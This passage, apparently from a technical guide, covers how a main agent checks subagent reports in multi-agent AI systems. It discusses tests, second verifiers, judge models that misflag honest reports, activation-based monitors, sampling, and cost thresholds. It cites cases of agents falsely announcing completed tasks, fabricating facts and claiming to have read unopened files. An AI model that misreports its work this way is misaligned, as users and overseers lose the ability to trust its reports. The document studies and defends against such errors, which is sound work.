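A test, a search or a file listing produces new evidence that doesn't depend on how carefully the subagent worked, so it can catch honest mistakes as well as false reports. If the refund script built the name `charge_v1` at runtime, a text search would miss the call, but a trial refund with the function disabled would fail immediately.

The main agent still has to choose a test that checks the claim. In one session that Yang and colleagues studied, an agent raised a service's default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page and search again to see all the serious findings. But the page always requested 100 results, so the new default never applied. Searching from the page would have exposed the problem, which a test of the service alone would have missed. In another session, the agent announced that all tasks were complete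 after two tests of a database migration passed, although the code skipped one kind of table that neither test covered.

The effort this check takes varies more than for any other. Searching `jobs/` takes one command, while a trial refund needs a copy of the payment system that can't charge real customers. Some claims have no practical test, such as a subagent's opinion about why sales fell last spring.

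Wang and colleagues traced errors through 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems and had Claude judge which controls could have reached each error. Several controls could apply to the same run.

| Control | Share of failed runs it could have reached |
| :- | :- |
| An independent judge that reads evidence the agents hadn't used | 74% |
| A fresh check of beliefs against the environment | 43% |
| A record of where each stored fact came from | 38% |
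| Tests | 21% |

These figures are roughly upper limits, because a control "reached" an error if it would have covered the right place, and nobody reran the tasks to see whether it would have caught the error. The figure for tests is low partly because most of these runs involved answering questions from the web, where there is often nothing to run. The record of sources was usually the most direct control for fabrications, since a rule against storing unsourced claims would have rejected them.

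### Why a second agent may add little

The main agent can check any kind of claim by sending the report to a second subagent and asking whether it is right. But subagents that run on the same model and read the same material tend to share errors, so the second will often miss what the first one missed.

Wang and colleagues found incorrect verification in 44 of the 95 failed runs. Some verifiers approved a fabricated fact, some reached the same wrong decision from the same inputs, and some confirmed the answer to a task that an earlier agent had garbled. In each case, the verifier added an opinion without supplying the missing evidence.

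Suppose a subagent sends 20 false reports and a reviewer catches ten of them. If a second reviewer also catches half and its errors are independent of the first one's, it will find five of the remaining ten. If it misses exactly the same reports as the first, it will find none, and the second review will only make the main agent more confident.

A second agent is more useful when it brings new evidence. In one of Wang and Mannby's simulations, a verifier that quoted the original source eliminated the errors of all three models tested. A verifier that asserted the right answer without quoting the source did about as well with two of the three. But the researchers had made sure that this verifier was right, and a main agent can't be sure that its verifier is.

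The brief to the second agent should therefore ask for new evidence instead of confirmation. "Find any code in `jobs/` that charges or refunds a customer, and list the functions it calls" doesn't reveal the expected answer, and it sends the agent to files the first one never opened. Using a different model may also help, since it is less likely to make the same mistakes, but it can still be misled by the same false document.

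A second run can also cost far more than other checks. In Wang and Mannby's experiments, each trial in which agents searched a folder cost about $0.27.

### A judge that punished honest reports

A model that judges reports can also be wrong, and its errors sometimes penalise the best reports. Rodrigues (2026) describes such a case from his own research in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*. The case involves messages between peer agents, not reports to a user or a main agent.

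A planning agent, a booking agent and an agent that advised on weather and dining planned a trip together. The booking agent's instructions named the wrong city. A judge model checked each message against six facts about the trip and flagged any that the message contradicted. When the agents could read one another's full messages, the average share of flagged facts rose from 28.9% to 55.4%. Rodrigues took this as evidence that the booking agent's error was spreading to the others.

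He then read the messages more closely. A planner might point out that the booking record listed Lisbon although the task called for Barcelona. A good teammate should do this, but the judge flagged the message because it contained the wrong city.

Rodrigues withdrew his earlier claim after having three other models relabel the facts in 1,832 saved messages, separating wrong values that an agent asserted as its own from those it attributed to someone else. Sharing messages had no clear effect on the share of asserted errors, which changed by −2.1 percentage points (95% interval −4.6 to +0.4). When he counted every mention of a wrong value, the increase reappeared, at 20 points. The planner and the adviser had written 50 of the messages after seeing the wrong city. According to the new labels, none of the 50 adopted the error; 49 attributed it to another source and one gave the right city.

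The corrected result isn't settled either, because it rests on only ten trials with full message sharing and no person has checked the labels yet. In a later set of trials with two Claude judges, sharing messages lowered asserted errors by 5.1 points if both judges had to agree on an error, but raised them by 1.6 points if one judge's label was enough. The evidence against the original judge is much stronger than the evidence that errors never spread.

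A main agent could easily make the same mistake with a subagent's report. If the subagent writes "the README lists `charge_v1` as unused, but the refund script calls it", a crude judge may reject the report for containing a false statement. The judge has to identify what the subagent itself is claiming. Rodrigues also recommends testing a judge on cases with known errors and comparing a sample of its verdicts with human labels.

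In his later runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often wrote out its reasoning first, and in 977 of 3,888 requests it hit the length limit before finishing its answer. The scoring rules counted any fact without a readable label as unflagged. A harness that automates this check should record an unfinished check as not done, because otherwise the judge will appear to have approved every fact it failed to label.

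Judging short messages is cheap. The 5,757 calls in the first re-scoring cost $2.71 in total, but a judge that also reads a long log would cost more.

### Looking for faults within the report

The easiest check is for the main agent to look for contradictions within the report, which requires no other source. For example, a subagent might say it searched 40 files but list only 31, or write "done" above a list of unfinished work. This check catches careless reports and some vague ones, but it misses any false report that is consistent, and models are good at writing consistent text.

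Asking the subagent how sure it is doesn't add much. *AGENTSEC01-BP03 Monitor for hallucination propagation*, a guidance page from Amazon Web Services, lists this as a common mistake because a model can sound confident about something it made up. The page recommends scoring each output against a reference text and, for difficult cases, having a second model compare the output with the original context. It gives no measurements of how well these checks work.

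It may be more useful to ask the subagent to review its own evidence. In *MCAIR*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier on three open models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. At each step, the classifier estimates the risk that the agent will falsely claim to have completed a task. If the risk is high, the harness interrupts and has the agent check whether its evidence supports its progress, whether any tool or file access failed, and whether it used a substitute source that it should disclose. The agent does a similar review before its final report.

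This reduced false claims of completion by 40.6% on average. The models were small (8 to 14 billion parameters) and were reporting to users. Developers can't normally read a closed model's activations, so they couldn't use the classifier with Claude or GPT subagents. They could still ask the same questions before accepting a report, but Xu and colleagues' result depends partly on asking at the right moment. The subagent's answers would also be new claims to check against the log.

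### How much a sample can find

The main agent may not be able to check every claim in a long report. If a share *q* of the claims is false and it checks *n* of them at random, its chance of finding at least one false claim is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If 10% of claims are false, ten checks have a 65% chance of finding at least one false claim, and it takes 29 checks to reach 95%. These figures assume that checking a false claim always reveals that it is false. If a check works only half the time, it has a 5% chance of finding a false claim instead of 10%, and the chance of finding at least one in ten checks falls to 40%.

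Finding no false claims in a sample is weaker evidence of a report's accuracy than it may seem. If the main agent checks ten claims and all of them are true, as many as 26% of the report's claims could still be false at the usual 95% confidence level.

Sampling is better for judging whether a subagent is reliable than for checking whether a particular decision is safe. If the subagent claims to have read all 40 files and the main agent looks for five random ones in the log, the main agent has a 74% chance of picking at least one of the nine unopened files, which would expose the false claim. But if it opens five random files to look for calls to `charge_v1`, it has only a one-in-eight chance of picking the refund script, so it needs to search all 40 before deleting the function.

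If the main agent finds one false claim in a report, it should also doubt the rest. AWS recommends that when a check finds a fabrication, the system should flag everything the same agent stored during that session until it has been rechecked, and alert any agents that may have used it. This seems right for reports too, because a subagent that invented one test result may have invented others.

### The errors that get past a check

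Some of the reports that the main agent accepts will be false even after a check. Suppose that, as in the break-even example, 70 of 100 reports are true, 20 are false and ten are openly inconclusive. If the main agent accepts all but the inconclusive ones without checking, 20 of the 90 accepted reports are false, or 22%. A check that catches half of the false reports and passes all the true ones leaves ten false reports among the 80 accepted, or 12.5%.

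For only 5% of accepted reports to be false, the check would have to catch about 82% of the false ones, and for 1%, about 96%. Rejecting more reports at random doesn't help. If the check that catches half of the false reports also rejects a tenth of the true ones, 13.7% of the accepted reports are false, slightly more than before, and the main agent has to redo seven good reports.

An independent second check that also catches half would cut the false share from 12.5% to 6.7%. A log comparison and a search miss different things, so combining them is usually better than running two reviews of the same text.

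### Deciding how much to check

A check is worth its price when the loss it can be expected to prevent is larger than its cost:

*p* · *d* · *L* > *k*

Here *p* is the chance that the report is false, *d* is the chance that the check catches a false report, *L* is the loss from acting on one, and *k* is the loss from running the check, including any time wasted on false alarms. The main agent will rarely know these numbers, but rough guesses are often enough.

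Yang and colleagues found that in ordinary coding work, after users challenged a false or unsupported claim, dealing with it took an average of 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time (median 5.6) and about four more messages from the user. If we use 12.7 minutes as the loss *L*, a half-minute check that catches half of the false reports saves more time than it takes once about 8% of reports are false. This estimate leaves out the user's time, so the real threshold is probably lower. It also covers only errors that someone noticed, and unnoticed errors may cause much larger losses.

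Checking a report matters more when the main agent can't undo the action that follows. If a mistake would take 20 hours to fix and only 1% of reports are false, the same check would be worth six minutes. Some losses, such as a leaked password, can't be reversed at all, so it makes little sense to save time on checking.

As a rule, the harness should compare every report with the log, because this takes almost no effort. If the next step takes little effort and is easy to reverse, such as reading another file or drafting a plan, the main agent can then go ahead. If other agents will build on the report, the main agent should also check the main claims against their sources, or a sample of them if there are many. Before it deletes something, spends money, publishes or sends a message, it should fully check the exact claim the action depends on against the source or the state of the system.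 If it can't, it should choose a step it can undo or ask the user.

This rule focuses checking on very few claims. Yang and colleagues contrast two errors. One was a miscounted directory, which left the comparison in the report usable. The other was a report that a fix was "already on that PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change), when the project had merged the pull request an hour before the fix existed. Someone relying on the second report might have shipped the software without the fix.

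The main agent can also reduce the harm a mistake would do, instead of looking harder for the mistake. In the shop example, it could leave `charge_v1` in place for a few days and have the function record every call. The refund script would appear in the record on the first night, and customers would still get their money.
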